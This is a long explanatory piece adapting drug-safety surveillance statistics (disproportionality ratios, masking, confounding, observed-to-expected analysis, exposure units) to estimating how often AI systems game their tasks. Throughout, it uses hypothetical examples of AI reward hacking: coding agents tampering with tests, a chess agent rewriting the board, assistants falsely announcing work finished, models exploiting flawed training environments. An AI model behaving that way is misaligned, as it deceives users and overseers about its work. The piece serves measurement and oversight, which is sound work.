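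A more elaborate version, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the pattern of ratios across the whole database to decide how much to shrink each one. It also adjusts the expected counts for differences between groups of reports, such as age groups. In all versions, the first report or two of a real but rare harm will not trigger a flag, so somebody has to notice them by reading.

### One confirmed signal and one unconfirmed

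Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, cites the diabetes drug pioglitazone as a success for disproportionality analysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). One such analysis found a possible increase in bladder cancer. Studies outside the database corroborated the risk, and the drug's label changed. Individual doctors have difficulty connecting bladder cancer with a drug, because the cancer is common enough to have many other explanations and appears long after treatment starts.

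The suspicion that GLP-1 receptor agonists cause pancreatitis has held up less well. These are another group of diabetes drugs, now also taken for weight loss. Fusaroli and colleagues use the suspicion as their example of how disproportionality can alarm clinicians without justification. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports about any diabetes drug would mention it more often than reports about, say, an antihistamine. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a 2026 analysis of the FDA's database, retrieved 21.6 million records and kept 18.3 million after removing duplicates. More reports make the ratio more precise, but they don't remove the effect of diabetes, because they come from the same kinds of patients.

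Khouri estimates that perhaps 60% to 70% of the changes to drug labels after launch come from reporting databases like the FDA's. That figure is stronger evidence for collecting reports than for calculating disproportionality ratios, since assessors also find problems by reading cases. Cutroneo and colleagues write that disproportionality rarely supports a regulatory decision on its own.

### Why the ratio is not a relative risk

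The PRR compares reports with other reports, and the table doesn't include patients who took a drug and stayed well. A PRR of 3 is therefore different from a relative risk of 3, though the two are easy to confuse. A relative risk of 3 means that people who take a drug suffer the event three times as often as people who don't.

The equation from the start of this subject, reports = exposure × incidence × reporting probability, makes the difference exact. Drug X's exposure multiplies both its liver-injury reports and its other reports, so it cancels when analysts divide one by the other. Reporting habits cancel too, provided that any extra willingness to report drug X applies equally to all its events. What remains is

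ROR = (relative incidence of the event) ÷ (relative incidence of all other reported events)

where "relative" means drug X compared with the other drugs. An ROR of 3 could mean that drug X triples liver injury and is otherwise average. It could also mean that drug X causes liver injury at the ordinary rate and only a third as many other reactions. And a drug that doubled every harm would have an ROR of 1 for each of them.

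This is a problem for AI because a model's PRR for gaming can rise just because the model makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose a developer releases a new version that makes half as many ordinary mistakes and games its tasks as often as before. If the old version had 100 gaming reports among 1,000, the new one, with the same use, would have 100 among 550. The gaming share would rise from 10% to about 18%, a PRR of 1.8.

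Researchers have compared ratios with relative risks from proper studies to see whether the two are correlated. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak, and limited to objective, predictable reactions unrelated to the patient's illness. They advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of two drugs. A low ratio isn't reassuring either, because people may under-report that event for that drug.

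### How one event hides another

Because every ratio depends on all the other reports, a large number of reports about one drug or reaction changes the ratios for everything else. This is called masking. The usual cause is a well-known reaction, such as bleeding with anticoagulants, that doctors expect and report often.

Suppose bleeding accounts for 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug and 2,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs. Both shares are 2%, so the PRR is 1 and gives no reason to investigate further. If 1,500 of those 2,000 bleeding reports concern a single anticoagulant with 5,000 reports in total, analysts can exclude that drug from the comparison. The comparison share then falls to 500 in 95,000, or 0.53%, and the new drug's PRR rises to 3.8.

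Masking also occurs within one product's own reports. If a drug gets thousands of reports of nausea, a few cases of liver injury will be a small share of its total. The standard check is to leave out the nausea reports and recalculate, but analysts have to suspect the problem first.

### When the patients differ

Diabetes drugs and pancreatitis are an example of confounding by indication. The illness that leads a doctor to prescribe the drug also makes the event more likely, so the drug appears responsible in the database. A cruder version occurs when a reporter records the illness itself as a side effect. Khouri told Retraction Watch about a paper that linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), a condition for which doctors prescribe it.

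Disease severity can also bias the analysis, because doctors often give the newest drug to the sickest patients, who have more bad outcomes whatever they take. Cutroneo and colleagues call this channelling bias and doubt that any adjustment can remove it entirely. Users may similarly save their hardest programming tasks for the newest AI model.

Analysts can reduce confounding by restricting the comparison, for example by comparing one diabetes drug only with other diabetes drugs. Restriction can also hide a real harm. If a cancer drug damages the heart, its ratio will look high against the whole database, but it may look normal against other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and planning restricted comparisons in advance as checks.

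### A reporting guideline and a flood of papers

Research on published disproportionality analyses found that over 75% omitted essential details, such as the comparison group or the threshold for a signal, and that over two-thirds over-interpreted their results. Typical errors were claiming that a drug caused a harm or calculating the harm's incidence from reports alone.

In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators wrote the READUS-PV guideline, presented in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). They proposed 97 items in a survey, voted on them in two rounds and settled the wording at a final meeting, where each decision needed 80% agreement. The final checklist has 32 recommendations for articles and 12 for abstracts. Authors should name the database in the title, explain why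 they did the analysis, justify how they grouped drugs and events, report their sensitivity analyses and describe any review of individual cases. They must also make clear that disproportionality alone cannot prove causation or measure incidence.

The guideline covers how to report an analysis, so a poorly designed study can still follow every item. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 commentary, acknowledges that the checklist came from a sound consensus process but calls its value in reducing false positives speculative until it is tested on real studies. The 2026 analysis of GLP-1 drugs includes completed checklists, which make its methods easy to follow but don't reduce the confounding.

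Retraction Watch reports that the number of studies mining the FDA's database for signals rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024. The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of these in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers, and in July 2025 it stopped considering uninvited ones. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* now requires independent validation and has rejected 739 submissions since July 2024. Khouri complains that in many of the papers "there is no research question" and the authors just pick a drug, run every event through the formula and list the results.

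Many papers also apply several formulas to the same data, which adds little because all the formulas start from the same four counts. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for example, describes a signal as high-confidence if it passes four methods. It then checks its results against VigiAccess, the public interface to the WHO's database, which includes many of the same reports.

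The growth extends beyond drug safety. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 open health datasets and found nine, including the FDA's, with signs of exploitation by paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale. The nine datasets yielded 23,005 publications in 2025, about 11,600 more than expected from earlier trends. That excess doesn't show that any particular paper is bad. Another of their signs is the rise from 26% to 55% in the share of papers on the FDA's database with "FAERS" in the title, mentioned in a blog post by the GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops standards for rating medical evidence. This sign is weaker than it looks because READUS-PV asks authors to name the database in the title.

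One researcher whose papers the Retraction Watch article mentions replied that journals should review such work more strictly instead of refusing it. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* had added staff to screen submissions and rejected over 80% of these papers, but still could not keep up. An open database of AI failures with neatly coded fields would probably attract similar papers, since a program could calculate thousands of model-and-failure ratios in an afternoon.

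### An invented example with AI models

The numbers in this example are invented. A database holds 1,000 reports of AI failures of all kinds, including wrong answers, deleted files and leaked data. Some describe test-tampering, a form of gaming in which a model alters the tests its program is supposed to pass.

| | Test-tampering | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
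| Other models | 60 | 740 | 800 |

Test-tampering makes up 20% of the reports about model A and 7.5% of the reports about the others, so the PRR is 20 ÷ 7.5 = 2.67. The ROR is (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (60 ÷ 740) = 3.08. The expected count is 200 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 20 reports and the actual count is 40, which gives an IC of about 1, with a lower limit of 0.46 after shrinkage. The chi-square is about 26, and model A passes every threshold.

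Model A's disproportionate share of test-tampering reports does not show that it cheats more, because most of its users are programmers and a model can only tamper with tests when its task has tests. Splitting the reports by use gives a different result.

| Use | Model A: tampering reports | Other models: tampering reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39 of 150 (26%) | 48 of 200 (24%) | 1.08 |
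| Everything else | 1 of 50 (2%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1.0 |
| All reports | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 2.67 |

Three-quarters of model A's reports come from coding, compared with a quarter of other models' reports. Tampering is common in coding reports about any model and rare in other reports, so a model with many coding reports will look prone to tampering even if it is no more prone than the others. Calculating the expected count separately for coding and other uses gives 37.3 and 1, a total of 38.3 instead of the 20 expected when all uses are pooled. The 40 observed reports are about 4% more than expected.

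The split removes most of the evidence against model A, but the 95% interval for the coding ratio runs from about 0.75 to 1.56, so model A's share could still be about 50% higher than the others'. The ratio of 1.0 outside coding depends on one report, and a second would double it. Coding is also a broad category. If model A's users let it work unattended for hours while other models mainly complete single lines of code, a finer split might change the ratio again, in either direction.

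The ratio of 1.08 also doesn't mean that tampering is rare, because it compares model A with other models that programmers use. If all of them tamper with tests every day, each will have a ratio near 1. The cancer drugs had the same problem, but it matters more for gaming, because developers train their models in similar ways and may give all of them the same bad habit.

Masking could hide the original pattern even without a split. Suppose a story about model A deleting a user's emails goes viral and 300 users send in similar complaints. Model A now has 500 reports, of which 40, or 8%, concern tampering, and the PRR falls from 2.67 to 1.07 even though the model's tampering hasn't changed. A viral story about tampering would raise the PRR, as publicity about one harm does for drugs.

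### What a collection must contain

The ratio in the example could be calculated only because the database also held 900 reports of wrong answers, deleted files and leaked data, which supplied the second column. A collection also needs to record the model and version each report concerns, the task the model was doing, and the date of the incident. The version matters because a developer may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Analysts need the date to check for effects of publicity and to avoid comparing a model from one year with rivals from another.

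A list of only gaming cases, such as Krakovna's, does not meet the first requirement, because gaming makes up 100% of the reports about every model and the ratio is always 1. The list does allow comparisons among kinds of gaming. If 30 of 50 cases about model A involved test-tampering, and 20 of 80 cases about other models did, the PRR would be 60% ÷ 25% = 2.4. That would suggest that when model A games a task, it tends to do so by tampering with tests, or that its users mostly notice that kind of gaming. It would not show whether model A games its tasks more often than other models.

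AIID does better on variety because it covers many kinds of harm. Abraham and colleagues report that by October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, which an automated tool had sorted into standard categories. Its weakness is that it has few fields. When Agarwal and Nene compared databases in 2024, AIID had fields for the date, the developer and the deployer, but none for the system's name or purpose. AIAAIC, a similar public database of AI incidents and controversies, had both, but neither database had a field for the version. The FDA publishes the coded fields of its reports and withholds the narratives to protect patients, whereas AIID has long narratives. Analysts could extract some of the missing details from its articles, but only where a journalist included them.

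The numbers per developer are also small. In May 2024, AIID held 657 incidents, of which 39 involved systems deployed by Tesla and 20 involved systems deployed by OpenAI. If 7 of the 657 had involved gaming, OpenAI's expected number would have been 0.2, and a single news story would have produced a ratio of nearly 5. Shrinkage would correctly keep that ratio from being flagged. Counting articles instead of incidents would only add duplicates. The number of incidents also depends on AIID's editors, who decide by hand which articles belong to the same incident, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) warns that such judgments can be inconsistent.

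The OECD's monitor also contains many kinds of harm, but like AIID it relies on the news, which favours sudden, dramatic events over slow or diffuse ones, as Mengesha and colleagues note. A disproportionality analysis would therefore compare newsworthy gaming with other newsworthy failures.

Incident datasets can easily lose the details needed for disproportionality analysis. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), for example, drew on the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and AIID to analyse 1,331 incidents involving children. Its researchers did not record which company provided or deployed each system, so nobody could use their dataset to build the rows of a two-by-two table. They also assigned each incident one main failure, the one closest to the harm, which was reasonable for their purpose but would hide gaming. If a recommendation system had learned to maximise viewing time by showing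 a child disturbing videos, the incident would probably be classed as harmful content, and the dataset would not record the flawed objective behind it.

Posts collected from X come closest to meeting the requirements. The dataset that Shaffer Shane and colleagues built records the product and the date of the post, and it includes a comparison group of ordinary errors. It does not reliably record the version, and the task is known only if the user mentioned it or the screenshot shows it. Analysts could roughly separate coding from other uses, much as in the invented example.

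The comparison group would still be unusual, because the search terms were words for misbehaviour. An ordinary bug got in mainly when a user described it in those words, for example by writing that an assistant had lied about a fix. If users of every product describe bugs that way equally often, the effect cancels out of the odds ratio, just as a general willingness to report does. It would not cancel if one product had a reputation for cheating and its users therefore called ordinary bugs lies more often.

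## From report counts to rates

Disproportionality analysis works without any figure for exposure. When analysts know roughly how many people took a drug, they can divide the number of reports by that number to get the reporting rate. People easily mistake this rate for a risk.

Suppose 2 million people take a drug for a year, 400 of them suffer liver failure, and 20 of those cases reach the regulator. The incidence is 400 in 2 million, or 1 in 5,000. The reporting rate is 20 in 2 million, or 1 in 100,000. The reporting rate is the incidence multiplied by the reporting probability, which is 5% here.

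Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition at a given time. It depends on how long the condition lasts as well as how often it begins. For gaming, prevalence is most useful for describing flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks and scoring rules on which developers train a system. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 environments, and its engineers build 20 with exploitable scoring rules every month and take three months to find and repair each one. About 60 flawed environments will be in use at any time, a prevalence of 2%.

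The FDA warns in its questions and answers about FAERS that the data "cannot be used to calculate the incidence of an adverse event or medication error". This warning applies to the reports alone, and analysts can sometimes learn more by comparing them with a rate from another source.

### Observed and expected cases

An observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of cases reported after a treatment with the number that would have followed it by coincidence. A well-documented example involves RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which is a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. US regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, the bowel blockage described earlier, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group. The difference could have been due to chance, but it led officials to check VAERS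 early.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, counted 15 reports. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June. New York hospital records from before the vaccine gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, where one infant-year is one infant followed for a year. The expected number of cases in the week after a dose is then

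expected cases = doses × length of the window × background rate

The 1.5 million doses give 1.5 million infant-weeks, or about 28,800 infant-years. At 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 14.7 cases would be expected; CDC gave a range of 14 to 16. Eleven infants vaccinated before June had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The ratio of observed to expected cases was therefore about 0.75, as if the vaccine slightly protected infants.

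CDC did not read it that way, because hospital records include nearly every serious case and VAERS does not. The ratio mixes the two:

observed ÷ expected = relative incidence × reporting probability

If VAERS had received half the cases, the true number would have been 22 and the ratio about 1.5. A ratio below 1 is therefore reassuring only if analysts know that most cases reach the database.

The timing of symptoms was another clue. CDC listed how many days after the dose each infant's symptoms began. In 12 of the 15 cases it was three to seven days, and no infant fell ill on the first or second day. People are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, but that bias should also produce many reports from the first two days. If symptoms were equally likely to begin on any of the seven days, the chance that all 12 cases began after the second day would be about 2%.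 This is weak evidence by itself, because almost any dozen numbers will contain some pattern, but later studies found the highest risk in the same days.

CDC also had figures from two places where investigators searched for cases instead of waiting for reports. At Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare organisation in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who never had the vaccine. In Minnesota the rate after a dose was 292. The Californian rate after a dose comes from a single infant and the Minnesotan one from three, and neither study could rule out chance. Despite this weak evidence, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November, partly because the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and a delay would do little harm.

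### What the controlled studies found

*Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001) reports that VAERS held 98 confirmed cases by December 1999. Of these, 60 began within a week of a dose, when 7 to 16 were expected. The ratio of reported to expected cases had risen from about 0.75 to between 4 and 9. Exposure had probably changed little, since the top of the expected range was still 16 and CDC had advised doctors in July to stop giving the vaccine. Most of the additional reports were presumably of older cases that came to light because of the publicity. In this case, stimulated reporting made the numbers more accurate because it added missing cases of a real harm.

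To measure the risk properly, researchers needed data other than reports. For *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, investigators searched hospital and radiology records in 19 states and found 429 infants with the blockage. They matched each one by age and birth hospital with healthy infants, 1,763 in all, and checked with healthcare providers which infants had received the vaccine. The blockage was 29.4 times as common as usual between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. The vaccine caused one additional case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants who received it.

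*Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarises a workshop that reviewed six such studies and settled on an estimate of about 1 case per 10,000 infants, with a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. Even the thorough sources needed checking. In a study of ten large healthcare organisations, reviewers who read the medical charts confirmed only 60% of the 67 cases that computerised diagnosis codes had identified.

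Subtracting the expected 7 to 16 cases from the 60 reported to VAERS leaves 44 to 53 additional cases. At the Kaiser Permanente average of 1.7 doses per infant, 1.5 million doses would have reached about 880,000 infants. That gives a rough rate of one additional case per 17,000 to 20,000 infants, about half the rate the workshop estimated, which fits the earlier finding that VAERS received 47% of cases. The same calculation in July 1999 would have found no additional cases.

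The expected number of cases can matter more than the observed number. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* reports a comparison of two newer rotavirus vaccines with historical rates. One had 6 cases of intussusception within a week of the first two doses, and the other had 8. The vaccine with 6 cases had a relative risk of 8.4, meaning only about 0.7 cases were expected. The other had a relative risk of 1.1, which could easily be chance.

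### Heart attacks and rofecoxib

The background rate must come from people like those who take the drug. FDA's guidance for companies, *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), defines it as the incidence of the event among patients who have the same disease but don't take the drug. For a diabetes drug and pancreatitis, that is the rate of pancreatitis among people with diabetes who don't take the drug.

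Even knowing the background rate exactly doesn't help much when the illness is common. The standard example is rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it.

Suppose a million patients take a painkiller for a year, and 1% of them would have had a heart attack without it, so analysts expect 10,000 heart attacks. The drug doubles the risk, and 20,000 patients have one. If doctors report 2% of these, the regulator receives 400 reports, and the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.04.

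By the formula above, the ratio exceeds 1 only if the relative incidence is greater than 1 divided by the reporting probability. For a drug that doubles the risk of a heart attack, doctors would have to report more than half of the heart attacks among its users. With a reporting probability of 6%, the median from the studies of under-reporting, a drug would have to make the event about 17 times as common. The trial avoided the problem by counting events in both groups, whether or not anyone suspected the drug.

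Some kinds of gaming have almost no background. An agent that plays legal chess never rewrites the stored position, so the expected number of rewritten boards is zero and every confirmed case is evidence of gaming. Other kinds resemble behavior that is common anyway, just as heart attacks are common among people who don't take a drug. Suppose a coding assistant wrongly announces that a job is finished in 2% of tasks because it makes mistakes, and a change in training adds another 0.5% because such announcements earn approval. Users will see slightly more of a familiar error, and their reports are unlikely to reveal the increase.

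### Correcting for missing reports

To correct for missing reports, analysts divide the number of reports by the product of exposure and reporting probability, as in the earlier calculation with Krakovna's 60 examples. Suppose developers run an AI system 1,000,000 times and a collection receives 50 confirmed reports of gaming. The table shows how the estimated rate depends on the share of gaming events that people report.

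| Share of events reported | Events | Incidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Half | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in ten | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One in a hundred | 5,000 | 1 in 200 |

The estimate changes by a factor of fifty between the second row and the last, although both rows use the same reports and runs. Chance has a much smaller effect, since with 50 reports, random variation alone gives a 95% range of about 37 to 66.

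Even such a wide range is enough to answer some questions. If every report describes a separate real event, the incidence is at least 1 in 20,000. A bank that can tolerate at most one case of gaming in a million runs can then reject the system without knowing the reporting probability. Anyone confident that people report at least 1 in 100 events can also rule out that the system games a tenth of its runs, because that would mean 100,000 events, of which people reported only 1 in 2,000.

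The same reasoning works for comparisons. If model B has 200 times as many reports per run as model A, and their reporting probabilities differ by at most a factor of fifty, B games at least four times as often. A threefold difference in reports per run could come entirely from differences in reporting. In Valencia, the reporting probabilities for the two Covid vaccine types differed by a factor of about four, even though trained professionals made the reports and all of them concerned one illness.

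An absence of reports also sets an upper limit on incidence. Under the statistical "rule of three", an event that has not occurred in n trials has a probability below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If 1% of cases are reported, no reports in a million runs would mean an incidence below about 3 in 10,000. This limit is useful if the 1% is a cautious guess, but not if the system hides its gaming so well that people would notice only one case in a million.

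### Exposure for AI systems

The calculation used runs without defining a run. For vaccines, analysts can choose between doses, infants and infant-years, and the choice changed the RotaShield figure from about 1 in 30,000 doses to about 1 in 18,000 infants. Gaming has more possible units, and they differ by much more.

| Unit of exposure | Question the rate answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | How many runs produce gaming at some point? | A long run is almost certain to include some |
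| Environment | How many have a flaw that the system exploits? | Ignores how often it exploits the flaw |
| Task attempt | In what share of attempts does the system game? | Attempts at one flawed task are nearly copies of each other |
| Session | How often does a piece of work with the system include gaming? | Sessions range from one question to days of work |
| User | How many people encounter gaming? | Treats occasional and constant users alike |

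Suppose a developer trains one model on 1,000 environments, with 10,000 attempts in each, and one environment has a flaw. The model exploits the flaw in 9,000 of its 10,000 attempts there. The developer could correctly report that gaming occurred in 0.09% of attempts, 0.1% of environments, or 100% of training runs, since there was only one run.

The 9,000 cases are also less evidence than they seem, because they all come from one mistake in one scoring rule. An analyst who treated them as independent events would get a very narrow 95% range for the rate per attempt, from 0.088% to 0.092%. That range only describes what this model did in this set of environments. For predicting how many of the next thousand environments will have such a flaw, the evidence is one case in 1,000 environments, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

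Analysts must also decide whether to count occasions on which gaming was impossible. Suppose users give a model a million tasks, of which 100,000 have tests and 5,000 have tests that the model can edit, and the model tampers with the tests in 500. It tampered in 0.05% of all tasks, 0.5% of those with tests, and 10% of those with tests it could edit. The last figure is the most informative about the model. The first is more useful for estimating how often users will run into the problem, but it would fall if more people used the model for tasks without tests, such as translation.

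Sessions vary in length, and epidemiologists handle a similar problem by counting time. An infant followed for two years contributes twice as many infant-years as one followed for a year. An agent that works for ten hours has more chances to game than one that answers a question, so agent-hours may be a better unit than sessions. Counting hours doesn't fully correct for session length, because the risk per hour may also rise as a session goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep ChatGPT's safeguards reliable in long conversations, which suggests that two long conversations can carry more risk than twenty short ones.

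A gaming rate also applies to only one version of a model, and developers may replace a version within weeks. Suppose a version handles a million tasks in January and games 1,000 of them. In February, 10 reports of those cases reach a collection, while the next version handles 4 million tasks and games none. Dividing February's reports by February's tasks would attribute the old version's gaming to the new one.

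### A framework for uncertain rates

Mengesha and colleagues developed a procedure for analysts who have neither a full count of events nor a measure of exposure. It begins with the monitoring question quoted earlier, whose four-part format, SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe), they adapted from a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. Analysts then estimate the harm and the exposure for two periods, usually consecutive years, and grade the evidence for each.

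| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, such as mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | Combined proxies | Several partial sources together allow an estimate |
| 3 | Expert judgment | No public figures support a rough estimate, so experts give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstention | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

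The number of incidents in a database is a minimum for the true number. Calculating a rate also requires an estimate of exposure, and the rate is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, so a precise crash count doesn't help much if the mileage is a guess.

Analysts next compare how fast harm and exposure changed. If harm grew more slowly than exposure, harm per unit of exposure fell. Analysts use the two trends to place the question in one of four categories.

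| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues warn that "mitigating" can apply when total harm is large and growing. If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable".

To decide what is too uncertain to classify, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. A program draws random values for all four estimates many times and counts how often each category comes up. It treats changes within about 5% as flat. Finally, it moves weight to "unclassifiable" if the direction of a trend varies across draws.

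The option to abstain is the most valuable part, and Mengesha and colleagues used it for two questions, which they judged unclassifiable. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, they found a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies, but no inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of this work. For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, nobody counts failed attacks. The main source they used recorded a drop in breaches at large firms from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

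They also abstained on deepfake investment scams, where they tried the correction for missing reports. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation, so they multiplied complaints by about 20. This gave roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. Both estimates use the same multiplier, so the increase reflects only the rise in complaints. If victims had become more willing to complain, the method would have counted that as more fraud.

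### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is the question about chatbots and self-harm for which they also searched AIID. The exposure is the number of conversations in which US users sought support, and the harm is the number in which the chatbot responded badly, in 2024 and in 2025. Nobody publishes either number, so they built both from proxies:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
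2. They assumed that 18% were in the United States and scaled up for other chatbots by ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Over each year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
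4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of bad responses, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm per exposure was therefore 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 in 2025, so the 2025 figure is 0.56 of the 2024 figure. Mengesha and colleagues print the calculation as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction, since 3 ÷ 1.7 is about 1.76. The correct calculation divides growth in harm by growth in exposure, 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that harm per conversation fell by a little under half while exposure tripled, which they classify as "mitigating".

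The more serious weakness is that the 0.60 is an assumption. This example calculates harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. The user numbers only determine how much each month counts towards the 2025 average, and the 0.15% cancels out. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation comes entirely from the assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8%.

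Those percentages come from tests of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that staff chose test conversations likely to produce bad responses, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The real share of bad responses in 2024 may therefore have been far below 60%. If every model's real rate was a tenth of its test rate, there were 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend is unchanged. If the tests exaggerate the failures of older models more than those of newer ones, for example because staff picked conversations that an older model had handled badly, the models improved less than the percentages suggest.

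The table recalculates the result under different assumptions, with users growing steadily through 2025.

| Assumption | Bad responses, 2024 | Bad responses, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Every month of 2025 counts equally | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Other chatbots, with 40% of conversations, did not improve | 60% | 44% | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT improved only in October, by 52% | 60% | 49% | 0.81 |
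| Real rates are a tenth of the test rates | 6% | 3.3% | 0.56 |

The 52% comes from the same OpenAI publication. It is the reduction in bad answers that clinicians found when they compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues assume a fall from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. The third row matters because OpenAI's figures cover only its own products, and Google had published nothing comparable about Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

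Harm per conversation falls in every row, so the direction of the trend is fairly robust, but its size is not. Mengesha and colleagues' program gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. Before the last step, which penalises doubt about direction, the same inputs give "mitigating" about 82%. The program also draws harm and exposure independently, but here harm was calculated from exposure, so an error in the user numbers would affect both and cancel out.

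The totals are less reliable than the trend. The 0.15% is a kind of prevalence, the share of users in one week, but the method needs a count of conversations. A user who discusses suicide with a chatbot in ten conversations counts once if they all happen in the same week, but ten times if they happen in ten different weeks. OpenAI measured the figure in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it back to January 2024. OpenAI cautions that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably, and a detector may flag many harmless conversations.

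The definition of a bad response is also uncertain. OpenAI's figures cover responses that don't fully comply with its guidelines, a broader category than responses that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The clinicians who rated responses about mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A later OpenAI update again measures progress on challenging internal cases, so it doesn't give the missing rate for ordinary use.

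Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. On the published assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, about 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Harm rose by two-thirds from one year to the next, even though the last month was no worse than the first. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period. In gaming, a new version can change the rate overnight, so a yearly comparison would often miss important changes.

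They treat AIID as some support because its minimum counts also rose between the two years. But their program for searching the database is supposed to return no verdict if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two, so AIID should not have counted as support.

### The framework applied to gaming

An analyst could follow the same steps for test-tampering by coding agents. The exposure would be the number of coding tasks with editable tests, estimated from published user numbers and surveys of how people use the product. The harm would be that number multiplied by the rate at which the agent tampers in the developer's evaluations. As in the self-harm example, dividing the harm by the exposure would just return the evaluation rate, which depends on how hard the developer tried to provoke tampering. The analyst might as well quote that rate directly and say which tasks it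 covers.

Starting from reports avoids that circularity but means estimating the reporting probability again. The 50 reports from a million runs gave an incidence between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. That fiftyfold range is within Mengesha and colleagues' limit of 100, so an analyst could offer it as a tier 3 estimate if experts agreed on it. The estimate would be of little use for detecting trends. If the reporting probability in each of two years could lie anywhere from 1% to 50%, independently of the other year, the number of reports per run would have to rise about sixteenfold before the analyst could be 95% confident that gaming had become more common.

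If the reporting probability stayed the same, it would cancel out of the comparison, and even a doubling of reports per run would be informative. The analyst would need evidence that it had stayed the same, such as a steady share of cases that a second, more thorough count also found. Without that evidence, the framework's rules suggest abstaining on any rise smaller than sixteenfold.

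## Frequencies measured with a known denominator

In active surveillance, drug researchers choose a group of patients, count them, and look for every event in the group, so they don't have to estimate the reporting probability. This costs far more than waiting for reports, but it measures incidence directly. AI researchers have begun to count gaming in the same way, in controlled tests and in records of ordinary work.

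### How drug researchers look for events

In a randomised trial, like the one that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib, patients are assigned at random to get the drug or not, so the difference between the two groups' rates estimates the drug's effect. For harms too rare to show up in a trial, researchers run cohort studies, which compare people who take a drug in ordinary care with similar people who don't. The Valencia study of Guillain-Barré syndrome was a cohort study based on health records. A cohort can include millions of people, but doctors chose who got the drug, so the groups may differ in ways that affect the result.

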